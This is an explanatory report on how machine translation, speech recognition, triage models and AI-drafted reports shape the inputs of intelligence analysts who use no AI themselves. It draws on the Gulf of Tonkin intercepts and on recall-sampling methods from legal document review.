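# How AI-processed inputs affect intelligence analysis that is meant to be free of AI

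## What an AI-free analysis channel is, and where AI enters its inputs

Intelligence analysts turn secret and public information about foreign governments, armed forces and other groups into judgments that a country's leaders can use. Agencies now do parts of this work with artificial intelligence (AI), software that has learned from data how to translate, sort, summarize or draft. Some proposals for crisis decision-making would include an AI-free channel, a group of analysts who use no AI tools themselves, so that leaders can check AI-assisted assessments against theirs. The AI-assisted channel is the ordinary analytic line, whose analysts use AI tools to search, draft or test their judgments.

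An analyst who uses no AI herself may still work from material that AI has processed, such as an intercept that a machine translated and a model selected from thousands, a press digest that a language model wrote, or a report that a colleague drafted with a chatbot. Any of these systems can shape her judgment even though she has never used it. This influence through an analyst's inputs is indirect contamination. An AI-free channel is worth having only if that influence can be kept small, or at least located.

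### From raw material to finished report

The U.S. Intelligence Community's public guide to its 18 organizations, *How the IC Works*, divides intelligence work into six steps. In the first, planning, policymakers and intelligence officials decide which questions need answers. In the second, collection, officers meet human sources, satellites photograph sites, listening posts intercept signals, and other staff gather newspapers, broadcasts and commercial data. This material is raw intelligence, which nobody has yet examined thoroughly.

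Processing puts this material into a form that analysts can use. Specialists decode messages, translate broadcasts, prepare imagery, and rewrite human-source reports so that someone who was not at the meeting can understand them. They also load the results into searchable systems. Linguists, imagery specialists and reports officers traditionally did most of this themselves. Their output is processed input, meaning material that a person or a machine has translated, transcribed, selected, summarized or rewritten before an analyst reads it.

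In the analysis step, specialists in a region or subject evaluate the information they have, add context and write an assessment. *What Is Intelligence*, an archived introduction to the American agencies, distinguishes reports based on a single type of collection, such as intercepts, from "all-source" reports, which draw on every type available. An assessment becomes finished intelligence once colleagues have reviewed it and the unit has issued it to outside readers. The best-known example of finished intelligence is the President's Daily Brief. In the dissemination step, finished intelligence goes to the president, the National Security Council, department heads, military commanders and Congress. Evaluation is listed as the last step, but in practice it happens during all the others.

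Analysts therefore depend on the work of many other people, including other analysts. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American nonprofit that works on technology and national security, studied analysts' daily work with an Australian institute. SCSP's *The Future of Intelligence Analysis* (2024) reports that in a typical product, a small number of strong pieces of evidence support the central argument. SCSP argued from this that analysts should use AI, since people who collate evidence by hand may miss an important item. But when a judgment rests on three or four items, one bad translation among them can also invalidate it.

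### Why leaders would want a channel without AI

People who imagine taking AI advice under pressure seem to want human advice to compare it with. In 2024, the Carnegie Endowment ran an exercise on an unfolding crisis over Taiwan and offered the participating experts a hypothetical AI assistant that could propose military actions and explain their likely consequences. The experts immediately asked about the underlying system and wanted to weigh its recommendations against those of the human experts around the table. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one exercise with an imaginary tool and no separate human unit was tested, but it suggests that leaders might use such a unit to check AI recommendations against human judgment.

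If the AI-assisted channel reports that an adversary is preparing to fire missiles and the AI-free channel reaches the same view, their agreement is informative only if the two could have erred separately. If each used its own evidence, or interpreted shared evidence independently, both would be wrong together only by coincidence, and a leader could reasonably take some reassurance from their agreement. If both relied on the same mistranslated sentence, the second assessment adds almost nothing. The mistranslation is a shared upstream error, meaning a mistake that arises in processing, reaches both channels and can mislead both in the same way. When channels are partly dependent, the confidence their agreement justifies depends on how often they fail together.

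Shared errors are also hard to notice because they make the channels agree. When only one channel makes a mistake, the channels disagree, which leads people to recheck the evidence. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Losing the Loop* describes a related problem in military operations, where commanders see the effects of a decision through the same data systems that informed it and end up inferring outcomes that nobody has directly observed.

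Analysts who use no AI can still produce analysis that AI has touched, because a model may have processed their inputs. A rule against chatbots, AI search and AI drafting is short and easy to enforce, and it is useful because it keeps a model from proposing the analysts' conclusions or framing their questions. But for the analysis to be untouched by AI, no model could have processed any of the inputs at any point from collection onward. A leader who hears that a team "does not use AI" could easily assume that this is true of its inputs, when the rule only covers the analysts' own work.

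### One intercepted call

In an invented case, a listening post records a four-minute call between an officer in a coastal missile brigade and the manager of a supply depot. The line is bad and both men speak a regional dialect. The officer wants fuel by a certain date, and he describes what will happen on that date with a word that can mean either an exercise or an operation.

Models may process the recording before any person hears it. Speaker-identification software attributes the call to the brigade's commander, although his deputy made it. Speech-recognition software transcribes the conversation in the original language and fills a half-second of static with the most likely word. A translation model then puts the transcript into English and has to pick one meaning for the ambiguous term, so it picks "operation". The English reads smoothly, and someone who knows only English has no sign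 that the original term could have meant something else.

The next step is triage, which selects the collected material that analysts will see or ranks it for them. A scoring model compares the call with the many thousands of others from that day, and the words "commander", "fuel" and "operation" push it near the top. If the translation had used "exercise" instead of "operation", the call might have landed in the discard pile, the collected items that no analyst receives. The choice of one English word therefore helped decide whether anyone reads the call. Some systems might triage first and translate afterwards, which changes how the errors from the two steps compound but doesn't eliminate either kind.

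A signals analyst in the AI-assisted channel has this call and six others. He uses a drafting tool to turn them into a report, and the tool writes that the brigade's commander is gathering fuel for an operation. He carefully checks the draft against the translations, and they match. A reviewer approves it, and it goes out as finished intelligence.

The report reaches an analyst in the AI-free channel. She also has a digest of the foreign press, in which a language model has condensed forty articles about the coast into two paragraphs. After a morning's careful work with a pen, she concludes that an attack is more likely than it was last week. The AI-assisted channel has reached the same conclusion. Six models have processed the material behind her judgment, one each for the voice, the transcript, the translation, the ranking, the report and the digest.

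She could have caught the problem by asking for the recording if she knew the dialect and had a reason to doubt the word, but nothing in the report gave her one. A human linguist might have made the same choice, and before AI both channels would have read that linguist's version, so shared upstream errors predate machine translation. But a single mistake by a model reaches further, because the model is apt to repeat the same translation in every similar call it processes, for every reader, whereas two linguists may well translate the word differently.

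### Four routes into the channel

The analyst in this story used no AI herself, but AI had translated and triaged material before she saw it, summarized open sources, and drafted reports she read. Her chance of noticing an error differs across these four uses.

Transcription and then translation change an item's content, but the original survives, so someone who knows the language and has the time can compare the two. Triage changes which items the analyst receives without changing their wording. A triage error leaves no faulty sentence for her to find, so someone has to search the discarded items to discover what is missing.

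An AI summary of open sources rewrites what it keeps and omits the rest, but the analyst can often look up the original articles because they are public. AI-drafted reports pose a social problem because they arrive with a colleague's name and a reviewer's approval, both of which analysts have learned to trust.

A ban on AI tools at her own desk closes none of these routes.

### What agencies have deployed, and what they have announced

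How much this matters in practice depends on how much AI processing already happens, and the public record on that is patchy. Agencies' statements tend to be general, and the specific claims often come from reporters and commentators.

AI already does some translation, transcription and triage. The Aspen Institute (2024) described the CIA as using AI for all three to help analysts get through vast amounts of information. The most specific account of AI use at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, is a 2026 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security publication. It says the agency's Human Language Technology program automates speaker identification and translation across more than 90 languages, so that analysts can triage millions of intercepts and concentrate on the relevant ones. The article is by an outside commentator, so its figures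 deserve some caution.

Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, said in August 2026 that the agency had relied on various forms of AI for many years, according to ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba*. GovCIO Media's *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China* reports that he said "decades". If so, going back to the tools of 2022, before chatbots became common, would not create a strictly AI-free channel. Kosiba also promised that people would always double-check and triple-check what models produce, but the check he described was for compliance with the law, not for whether a translation is right.

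NSA is still planning its wider use of AI to sort information. In September 2026 David Imbordino, who heads the agency's cybersecurity directorate, told a conference that it was "looking at how to use an AI where we could triage so much more". He expected analysts to soon use AI tools to evaluate scattered pieces of information much faster than they can with current methods, which can take days or weeks (Defense One, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). *How Intelligence Agencies Are Changing to Embrace AI* (Collins, 2026) relays press reports, based on unnamed sources, of a reorganization that would give NSA a mission center for AI, with work starting in October 2026 and full operation in January 2027.

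The evidence is firmer for open sources, because the CIA has talked about its tool, OSIRIS. The tool comes from the Open Source Enterprise, the CIA unit for publicly available information. Pulju (2024), in *Debating How the IC Should Approach Open Source Intelligence*, an article in the CIA's journal, says OSIRIS applies generative AI to a wide range of open-source material. It reached initial operational capability in 2023 and is available to the other agencies. Thousands of analysts across the 18 agencies were using it, according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Takeaways*, a news story from the tool's early period. In an undated interview that SecurityWeek published, a CIA technologist called OSIRIS the only large language model the agency had disclosed, and said the CIA uses other AI tools to process huge amounts of foreign-language content, including video.

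Analysts have long depended on others to read the foreign press for them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Open Source Center (OSC) Becomes Open Source Enterprise (OSE)* (2015) recounts that the unit's forerunner, the Foreign Broadcast Information Service, gathered and translated world news for half a century. AI tools such as OSIRIS now do some of the condensing. At the roundtable that Pulju reports, one official said that open sources could satisfy 60 to 70 percent of American intelligence requirements, and another put the share as high as 80 percent. Both run open-source programs and were arguing that agencies neglect them, so the figures are best read as a case for more funding. Even at half those shares, OSIRIS and similar tools would be a main source of what an unaided analyst reads.

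AI-drafted reports are the newest route and the one with the least public evidence. On April 9, 2026, CIA Deputy Director Michael Ellis said that the agency had run more than 300 AI projects in the previous year and had, for the first time, used AI to generate an intelligence report. That wording follows Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'*. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) goes further and describes the report as written with no human involvement, and OODA Loop's *CIA is trusting AI to help analyze intel from human spies* repeats the phrase "first-ever autonomous intelligence report". "Used AI to generate" is the weakest claim and the safest to rely on. Neither Defense One nor Semafor gives the report's subject, its readers or how it was reviewed, so it is unclear whether it was finished intelligence that an analyst elsewhere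 could have received.

The figure of 300 may also include projects that never reach an analyst. Kommersant's *ЦРУ использует ИИ для анализа данных и поиска шпионов*, a Russian summary of Politico's coverage, reports that the CIA tested the projects, some of which involved translation and processing large data sets.

The AI "coworkers" in the headlines are a plan that Ellis announced. He said that AI assistants in the agency's analytic platforms would help draft key judgments, edit for clarity, compare drafts with tradecraft standards, and triage and flag trends for people to review. Semafor puts the timeline at two years, while Defense One reports only "in coming years". Key judgments are the conclusions at the top of a report, often the only part a busy reader reads. If the plan goes ahead, an AI-free channel that uses the CIA's finished reports will be relying on conclusions partly drafted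 by AI. Ellis insisted that the tools would not do the analysts' thinking for them.

The CIA has published less detail about how it uses AI, but it has been more explicit that it is expanding that use. In a speech on June 30, 2026, posted as CIA's *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon Web Services Summit* (2026), John Ratcliffe spoke of "our widespread adoption of AI" and of the need to give new tools to "every officer in every position". He mentioned no exceptions, so anyone who wanted to staff an AI-free channel inside the agency would have to obtain an exemption from that policy. The change has been quick, since as recently as September 2024 SCSP reported that analytic managers in the United States and Australia had banned generative AI or limited it to narrow jobs such as summarizing documents.

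Less is public about other countries. Semafor reports that Britain's foreign intelligence service, MI6, was using AI in 2024, but doesn't say for what. The Joint Intelligence Organisation, which supports intelligence assessment at the center of the British government, commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (2024) from CETaS, a research center at the Alan Turing Institute. The commission shows official interest in the subject but doesn't establish that AI has been deployed. Allies' practices matter to an American channel because the U.S. Intelligence Community counts foreign services among its critical partners. Even if the channel excluded every AI product of its own government, its analysts could still receive a partner's report without knowing which models the partner had used on it.

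## Machine translation and transcription of intercepts

Transcribing and translating an intercepted phone call may involve several programs. Besides the speech recognizer and the translation model, other software may pick out the stretches of the recording that contain speech, add punctuation, delete hesitations or polish the English. Each program works from the output of the one before it, so later programs can't restore a word that an earlier one lost. For an intercepted email or chat message, processing starts at translation.

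### From sound to text

A speech recognizer can replace one word with another, leave a word out or insert a word that nobody spoke. Engineers usually grade it by its word error rate, which is the number of these errors divided by the number of words spoken. This measure gives every word equal weight. In a 20-word sentence, omitting either "um" or "not" adds five percentage points to the error rate. Names are especially prone to error because those of obscure officers and villages rarely appear in the training data, so the recognizer tends to write a more common word that sounds similar.

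Some omissions are deliberate. Mei, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies*, audited six commercial services using transcripts from October 2023 and found that most deleted filler words such as "um" by default. OpenAI's recognizer, Whisper, sometimes deleted repeated words as well. These deletions make a business meeting easier to read, but they can hide a speaker's hesitation in an intercept. An officer who says "we, um, we will be ready by Friday" may have doubts about Friday, yet the cleaned transcript reads as a firm promise. A transcript also leaves out tone of voice, so sarcastic or fearful remarks read as plain statements.

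Insertions can be whole sentences. In the spring of 2023, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024, *Careless Whisper*) ran Whisper on 13,140 short recordings of English speakers with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. In 187 recordings, or 1.4 percent, Whisper added phrases or sentences that were not in the audio. The researchers judged 38 percent of these additions harmful, for instance because they described violence or made up names. When one speaker said only that a boy was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added that he had killed a number of people. Additions were more common in recordings with long pauses. The researchers found them by running the same audio twice, since the invented text usually changed between runs and the accurate text did not. This check requires the audio, so someone who has only the transcript can't do it.

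Systems newer than those from 2023 still have this fault. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) tested a later version of Whisper on audio without speech, and it produced words for 61.9 percent of 42 silent clips and 97 percent of 600 music clips. Whisper uses one component to analyze sound and a language model to write the text. When the sound offers little evidence, the language model still produces a likely sentence. Measured rates depend heavily on the audio and on what researchers count as an error. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that Barański and colleagues got text from 40.3 percent of non-speech inputs in 2025.

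Accuracy also drops sharply outside clean recordings of standard speech. In Zolkepli's tests, the same version of Whisper had a word error rate of 3.5 percent on people reading English aloud and 31.8 percent on real Malaysian speech, in which one sentence may mix Malay, English, Mandarin and Tamil. In his small check of 58 languages, with 20 clips in each, Whisper had a character error rate of at least 15 percent in 23 languages. Dialect causes errors even within a well-supported language. *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024) found invented sentences in four of 16 transcribed conversations and no pattern in when they occurred.

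Engineers can train a recognizer to produce no text when nobody is speaking, but this may make it miss real speech. One Malay version that Zolkepli tested produced words for 16.7 percent of the silent clips, but it recovered 41.1 percent of spoken phrases, compared with 69.8 percent for the standard version. The tradeoff isn't inevitable, since his own retrained version produced words for 2.4 percent of the silent clips and recovered 82.7 percent of spoken phrases.

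Intercepted calls can combine poor connections, long pauses, dialect and switches between languages. Agencies may well use recognizers other than Whisper, and some newer ones are more accurate in the languages they cover, so none of these rates applies directly. Still, they suggest that an agency should test its recognizer on its own recordings before it trusts a published score.

### From text to English

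Translation often forces a choice that the original left open. Persian has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so an English translation that mentions an unnamed courier has to specify the courier's sex or avoid the pronoun. A single syllable at the start of a Persian verb can make a sentence negative, so a typing error there can reverse the meaning. Hedges and polite forms are easy to lose because the English often reads better without them.

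Older translation software made some of these choices visible. Motrans, a rule-based system that American agencies still use, builds its output from dictionaries. One Persian word can mean "who" or "when", and Motrans prints "who/when", so the reader can see the ambiguity. A neural system, which learns to translate from many example sentences, typically prints a smooth sentence with only one of the two, and the reader has no reason to suspect that the word was ambiguous.

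In *Improving MT-enabled Triage Performance with Multiple MT Outputs* (Martindale and Carpuat, 2025), Persian-language analysts graded translations of 556 online comments by both types of system. They rated 23 percent of the translations from NLLB-200, a neural model, as good or excellent, compared with 15 percent of those from Motrans. But 17 percent of NLLB-200's translations, compared with 11 percent of Motrans's, were so far from the original that a reader could not reliably tell even whether the comment was relevant. NLLB-200's output was also smoother, so readers had fewer signs that a translation had failed.

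People who don't know the original language have difficulty noticing errors in a machine translation. *Toward Machine Translation Literacy* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied 452 people in a public museum and found that those who didn't know the language often relied too much on flawed translations, because they could not evaluate them and had no alternative.

Software that processes the translations may also fail to detect lost detail. *The Devil is in the Details* (2025) examined how machine-translated texts affect ConfliBERT, a language model for analyzing text about political conflict. Translation had reduced the rare and specialized vocabulary, and the model tended to score better on the translated texts because they were simpler. A sorting model's good performance on translated intercepts is therefore weak evidence that the translations kept the details an analyst needs.

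An invented example shows how small losses add up. A Russian-speaking border commander says of a patrol on the other side, *Podoydut blizhe, mozhet, i otkroyem ogon*. Word for word, this is "will come closer, maybe, and will open fire". Spoken Russian can express a condition through intonation, without a word for "if", and the commander's voice rises over the first two words. A Russian listener understands him to mean "If they come closer, we might open fire."

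Static covers *mozhet* ("maybe"), so the recognizer leaves it out. It also puts a period after *blizhe* ("closer"), where the commander paused. The transcript now presents his tentative, conditional threat as two flat statements, which the translation model accurately renders as "They will come closer. And we will open fire."

The recognizer dropped one of six words, a word error rate of 17 percent, which is much better than Whisper's result on Malaysian speech. The misplaced period doesn't count, because testers usually strip punctuation before they compare texts. A linguist who checked the English translation against the Russian transcript would approve it, because the missing "if" can be heard only in the recording.

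### How well analysts judge translated material

Unusually, Martindale and Carpuat tested working analysts. Their subjects were 26 people at a U.S. intelligence agency who knew little or no Persian and had at least three months' experience using machine translation to sort foreign-language material. In this task, which the researchers call scanning, an analyst reads a machine translation and marks the document as relevant or as "nothing to report". The researchers knew of no earlier study of scanning in intelligence work.

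The researchers used readers' comments from Persian-language news sites because they could not use real intercepts for security reasons. Some comments were about Russia's war in Ukraine and others about Hezbollah and ISIS. Of the 61 comments, 32 were relevant. For each relevant comment, analysts also had to identify the country or group in question and decide whether the writer viewed it positively or negatively, which the study calls sentiment. They rated their confidence as they went. Two Persian-language analysts had already worked out the correct answers from the originals.

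Twelve analysts saw one neural translation of each comment, from NLLB-200. The other 14 also saw a second neural translation from SYSTRAN, a commercial system. All 26 analysts also saw the Motrans version in half of their tasks.

Analysts with a single neural translation identified the right entity nearly 80 percent of the time and the right sentiment 70.5 percent of the time. Their accuracy on sentiment was only modestly higher when the translation conveyed at least the gist (72.5 percent) than when it did not (67.7 percent).

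Adding the second neural translation clearly improved judgments of relevance, multiplying the odds of a correct answer by 2.26. An analyst who had been right 75 percent of the time would now be right 87 percent of the time. Adding only Motrans would bring her to about 82 percent. Adding both would bring her to about 84 percent, slightly worse than adding only the second neural translation. Motrans was most useful for identifying entities, where analysts could search its literal output for names.

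No combination significantly improved judgments of sentiment. A reader has to grasp a speaker's attitude to tell a threat from a complaint, and a written assessment depends on that level of understanding.

When the analysts were more confident, their odds of judging relevance correctly were about three times as high. The second translation made them more confident without weakening that link. They evidently had some sense of when a translation was unreliable, but an analyst in another unit who later receives the document won't know about their doubts unless they write them down.

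The study has limits that affect how well its results generalize. The researchers deliberately included some comments that NLLB-200 had translated misleadingly but SYSTRAN or Motrans had translated adequately. This probably made the baseline look worse than it would in everyday work and the gain from a second translation look larger. Still, 42 percent of the analysts found the tasks about as hard as their usual ones, while another 42 percent found them harder. The material was written text, so the study did not involve speech recognition. The researchers also prepared the translations before large language models were available to them.

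### What newer translation models change

The best translation models have improved a great deal since then. *North Small Translate* (2026), a report on a Cohere translation model, describes a widely used test as mostly "solved" by the leading systems. That test covers translation from English into 55 languages and dialects, whereas an American intelligence agency mostly needs translation into English. The 2026 test from WMT, the main annual conference on machine translation, is significantly harder. WMT has also added languages with little training text, such as Bhojpuri and Maasai in 2025, but only for translation from English.

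Conditions in these tests are also more favorable than those at an intercept desk. For the 2026 test, Cohere's team used a language model to grade the translations and gave it a transcript that people had cleaned up, so that speech recognition errors would not affect the grading. An analyst who reads a machine translation of a phone call has no clean transcript to compare it with.

Grading translations is a problem now that most of them are good. *North Small Translate* reports that older automatic scores no longer match human judgments well. Human judgments are unreliable too. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement on detailed evaluations of translations, and on some tasks people agreed with one another no more than they agreed with a model. An agency can therefore learn very little from small differences between the scores of leading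 systems.

A current language model would probably have translated many of the 61 Persian comments better than NLLB-200 did, and fewer comments would have misled the analysts. The remaining errors could be harder to catch because the text around them would be accurate as well as fluent. Martindale and Carpuat leave tests of language models to future work, and suggest that one model could produce several translations of the same text, which would take fewer resources than running two systems. But they had picked NLLB-200 and SYSTRAN because the two were trained on different data and were unlikely to produce the same false content, and several translations from one model would provide less of that protection.

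### What a linguist's check can recover

Martindale and Carpuat describe a safeguard the agencies already have. Analysts who don't know a language use machine translation only to pick out documents. Human translators then translate those documents before further analysis, and nobody reports from machine output until someone who knows the language has verified it. The researchers recommend keeping this rule because their extra translations did not reliably help with sentiment.

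Where an agency follows the rule, it protects the wording that analysts in an AI-free channel read. They get English that a linguist has written or approved, and the machine's version is used only before the material reaches them. For phone calls, the linguist has to listen to the recording, as the border commander's threat showed. Starting from the machine's English is also risky, because it may draw the linguist toward the machine's reading of an ambiguous phrase.

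The rule does not recover documents that an analyst wrongly dismissed while scanning. Suppose 1,000 documents come in, 100 of them matter, and the analyst judges 75 percent of each kind correctly. She forwards 75 documents that matter and 225 that don't. The linguists reject the 225 and translate the 75 properly, so no mistranslation gets into a report. She labels the other 25 documents that matter "nothing to report", and no linguist opens them.

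Better linguists would not help with those 25 documents, because the linguists' check begins after the documents have been discarded. Only a search of the discard pile would reveal them. If the AI-free and AI-assisted channels both draw on the forwarded documents, both will be missing the same 25.

### The Gulf of Tonkin, August 1964

Human translators can also mislead everyone who depends on them. On August 2, 1964, North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the American destroyer *Maddox* in the Gulf of Tonkin. Two days later, the *Maddox* and another destroyer, the *Turner Joy*, reported a second attack. President Lyndon Johnson ordered retaliatory air strikes, and Congress passed a resolution giving him broad authority to use force in Southeast Asia. NSA historian Robert Hanyok later reviewed 122 signals intelligence reports and related records, and concluded in *Skunks, Bogies, Silent Hounds,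 and the Flying Fish* that the second attack never happened. North Vietnam's navy had spent that night salvaging two boats from the first fight.

The trouble began when American Marines at a listening post in Phu Bai, South Vietnam, read an intercepted order as a plan for an operation against the destroyers and sent out a warning. The order named no target. Its phrase *hanh quan* can mean a military operation but also a long movement or voyage, and in this case it referred to moving the boats. A U.S. Navy station at San Miguel in the Philippines translated the same message as an order about refueling, but gave its report a lower priority, so it came out about two hours after the destroyers had stopped shooting. Captain John Herrick, who commanded the patrol from the *Maddox*, didn't know that the Marines' warning was an interpretation and took it for the enemy's actual plan.

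Within an hour of the supposed battle, Herrick expressed doubts about it. Johnson had already approved a strike, but his administration wanted confirmation, and that afternoon NSA issued a translation that seemed to provide it. In this translation, a North Vietnamese naval authority claimed to have shot down two planes and reported that "we had sacrificed two ships". San Miguel's earlier translation had "two comrades" instead of "two ships".

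Hanyok found that NSA had probably also joined two separate messages into one. The first most likely described the losses of August 2. The second described what the North Vietnamese could see from a distance that night, probably American flares and gunfire. Together they read like an account of one battle. The translation left out the time on the original message, which was barely an hour after the destroyers opened fire, too early for a report on the outcome.

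Defense Secretary Robert McNamara and the Joint Chiefs of Staff listed five pieces of evidence that the attack had taken place. Two of the five, the planes and the sacrificed boats, came from this one translation. A reader would have counted them as separate evidence, although a single translation error could undermine both.

NSA's selection of reports made matters worse. In October 1964, it compiled a chronology of the crisis that used six of the 59 relevant intelligence reports on the supposed second attack. All six seemed to point to hostile intent. The 53 it left out included the reports on the salvage work. Hanyok describes tired and fairly inexperienced linguists working 12- to 16-hour shifts, and staff who wanted to support the Navy's claim. He does not think that officials conspired to fabricate evidence.

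*The Gulf of Tonkin Mystery* (2005), an NSA paper by the agency's policy director, Louis Giles, challenges parts of Hanyok's account, and Hanyok answered in *A Response to "The SIGINT Hounds Were Howling"* (2006). Giles said Hanyok had made an even more convincing case that there was no second attack, so they seem to disagree mainly about how the agency handled its reports.

Linguists had produced all of these translations, so a rule requiring a linguist's approval would not have stopped the error, but comparing the San Miguel and NSA versions might have. Johnson's memoirs suggest that the ambiguity reached him, since he recalled experts saying that the phrase could mean either two boats or two men. A second translation helps only if someone responds to a disagreement by checking the original. The public could not compare the versions for about four decades, until NSA declassified nearly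 200 documents in 2005 and 2006 (U.S. Naval Institute, *Truth About Tonkin*, 2008).

### What machines add to an old problem

In 1964, two stations produced different English translations of the same intercept because different people had translated it. If both had used the same translation model, they would probably have sent Washington the same sentence, and nobody would have seen a discrepancy. The AI-free and AI-assisted channels have the same problem whenever one system translates for both, and hiring more analysts for either channel would not restore the differences between translations.

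A model's repeated errors can also look like corroboration. If a model consistently mistranslates "exercise" as "operation", an analyst may read a dozen intercepts about an operation and believe she has a dozen separate indications. Speech recognizers also repeat errors. Zolkepli collected 40,891 phrases, in 100 languages, that Whisper tends to produce when nobody has spoken. Many readers would recognize "thank you for watching" as junk in a military intercept, but they would have more trouble with a stock phrase that an officer might plausibly say.

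Buying the two channels' software from different companies may not fully separate them. Zolkepli notes that several newer recognizers were trained on transcripts produced by Whisper. Their engineers first filtered out text that Whisper had invented, but he argues that the new models can still pick up the same fault because their training data has few examples where the correct transcript is blank. He infers this from how engineers built the training data, since the five models he tested did not include those recognizers. The inference is plausible enough that an agency should ask what a second system was trained on before counting it as independent.

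At the rate Koenecke and colleagues measured in 2023, transcribing a million ten-second recordings, or about 2,800 hours of audio, would produce roughly 14,000 transcripts with invented text. The rate for a current system on real intercepts could be much lower or much higher.

An agency can at least correct consistent errors in bulk. Once someone discovers that a model misreads *hanh quan*, the agency can find and redo every translation of a text containing the phrase. It could hardly do the same for the habitual errors of a linguist who retired ten years ago. But the agency needs to have kept the original recordings and texts, and to know which model produced each translation. Hanyok searched NSA's archives for the Vietnamese text behind the "two ships" and could not find it.

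## Collection sorted by models before analysts see it

An analyst might check a mistranslated sentence because it reads oddly or contradicts another report, but she gets no such cue about an intercept that a model has discarded. The items she does receive may even be more consistent with each other without it.

### How a model decides what to forward

A triage model usually learns from old items that analysts have labeled as relevant or irrelevant to some question, such as whether a missile brigade is preparing to move. It then gives each new item a score that estimates how likely an analyst would be to call it relevant. The agency can forward every item that scores above a set threshold, or only as many of the highest-scoring items as its analysts have time to read.

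The choice between a threshold and a ranking with a fixed quota matters most in a crisis, when the volume of relevant traffic rises. With a threshold, analysts' queues get longer, so they know they are falling behind. With a ranking and a fixed quota, the queues stay the same length and the score an item needs goes up. A call that would have reached an analyst in a quiet week may then go unread during the crisis, and she will see nothing unusual in her queue.

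NSA is still planning its wider use of AI triage, but models already sort imagery. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's web page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes Maven, whose models detect objects in images and video and direct analysts to abnormal or significant activity in near real time. The agency expects that geographic data could triple over the next five to ten years, so it will presumably depend on this sorting even more. The page gives no figure for the share of significant activity that the models overlook.

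### Recall, precision and an empty sample

Recall is the share of all relevant items that triage forwards, and precision is the share of forwarded items that are relevant. An agency can usually raise recall by lowering the threshold, but precision then falls and its analysts have to read more irrelevant items.

Suppose an agency collects 1,000,000 items, of which 1,000 are relevant. The model forwards 20,000 items, including 900 of the relevant ones.

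| | Relevant | Irrelevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarded | 900 | 19,100 | 20,000 |
| Discarded | 100 | 979,900 | 980,000 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

Recall is 900 out of 1,000, or 90 percent. Precision is low, at 900 out of 20,000, or 4.5 percent, but analysts who picked 20,000 items at random would find only about 20 relevant ones.

Analysts can work out precision from the items they read, but they can't work out recall, however carefully they read. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026) prove this in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* by comparing two collections with identical forwarded items. Nothing in the first collection's discard pile is relevant, while everything in the second's is. Someone who examines only the forwarded items can't tell the two collections apart, so the only limit she can guarantee on the number of misses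 is the size of the whole discard pile.

So somebody has to read discarded items. Suppose a reviewer reads a random sample of 3,000. About one discarded item in 9,800 is relevant, so the chance that the sample contains no relevant items is (1 − 100/980,000)^3,000, or about 74 percent.

A sample with no relevant items still limits how many misses there could be. If a share *p* of the pile is relevant, the chance of finding none in a sample of 3,000 items is about (1 − *p*)^3,000. This chance falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent, so a reviewer who finds none can be 95 percent confident that the true share is no higher than about 0.1 percent. Statisticians call this the rule of three because the limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.

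A limit of 0.1 percent still allows for 980 missed items in a pile of 980,000. If the model had missed that many relevant items and forwarded 900, its recall would be about 48 percent. The reviewer therefore can't tell from an empty sample whether the model finds nine-tenths of the relevant material or less than half. Finding one relevant item in the sample wouldn't help much either, because it would suggest about 327 in the pile and a recall of 73 percent. The reviewer's best estimate would be 100 percent, 73 percent or something lower, so it could not match the true 90 percent.

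A larger sample gives a better answer but requires much more reading. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show that the number of discarded items a reviewer must read grows with the size of the pile divided by the number of misses she wants to rule out. No method can guarantee the result with substantially less reading, even if she also reads every forwarded item. In the example, she could rule out 100 misses with 95 percent confidence only if she read about 29,000 discarded items, more than the model forwarded, and found nothing relevant. Because the pile does contain 100 relevant items, she would more likely find about three, which would establish a recall of at least about 77 percent.

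The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognizes every relevant item she reads. If engineers use the misses she found to improve the model, she needs a fresh sample to test the new version.

### The elusion test in legal document review

This kind of check comes from lawsuits in which a company must search millions of documents and hand over the relevant ones. After the lawyers' software sorts the documents, an elusion test takes a random sample of those that nobody plans to hand over or review. The elusion rate is the proportion of the sample that is relevant. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, an article from ACEDS, a professional body for legal search specialists, explains part of the test's appeal: when relevant documents are rare, estimating recall from a random sample of the whole collection takes a great deal of reading.

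Rarity also makes a low elusion rate look more impressive than it is. The rate in the example is 0.01 percent, but a model that forwarded nothing would have a rate of only 0.1 percent.

Lawyers have often trusted small samples too much. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (2021) describes "an odd fixation" in the field on samples of 2,399 documents, the size that gives 95 percent confidence and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. In a discard pile of 980,000, 2 percentage points is 19,600 items, nearly 20 times the number of relevant items in the whole collection. The uncertainty is smaller when a sample of 2,399 contains nothing relevant, but even then the pile could contain about 1,200 relevant items. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021) says that vendors and commentators have grossly exaggerated how accurately sampling can estimate recall, and that quoting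 a margin of error adds to the impression of precision.

Stratified sampling, which divides a collection into parts and samples each at its own rate, can make the same amount of reading more informative. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, explains that reviewers can improve their estimates with other evidence about which parts are likely to contain relevant documents. For triage, the obvious evidence is the model's score. Suppose that 80 of the 100 missed items are among the 80,000 that scored just below the cutoff, and that the reviewer draws 2,000 of her 3,000 sampled items from that group. Her chance of finding at least one relevant item rises from 26 percent to about 87 percent.

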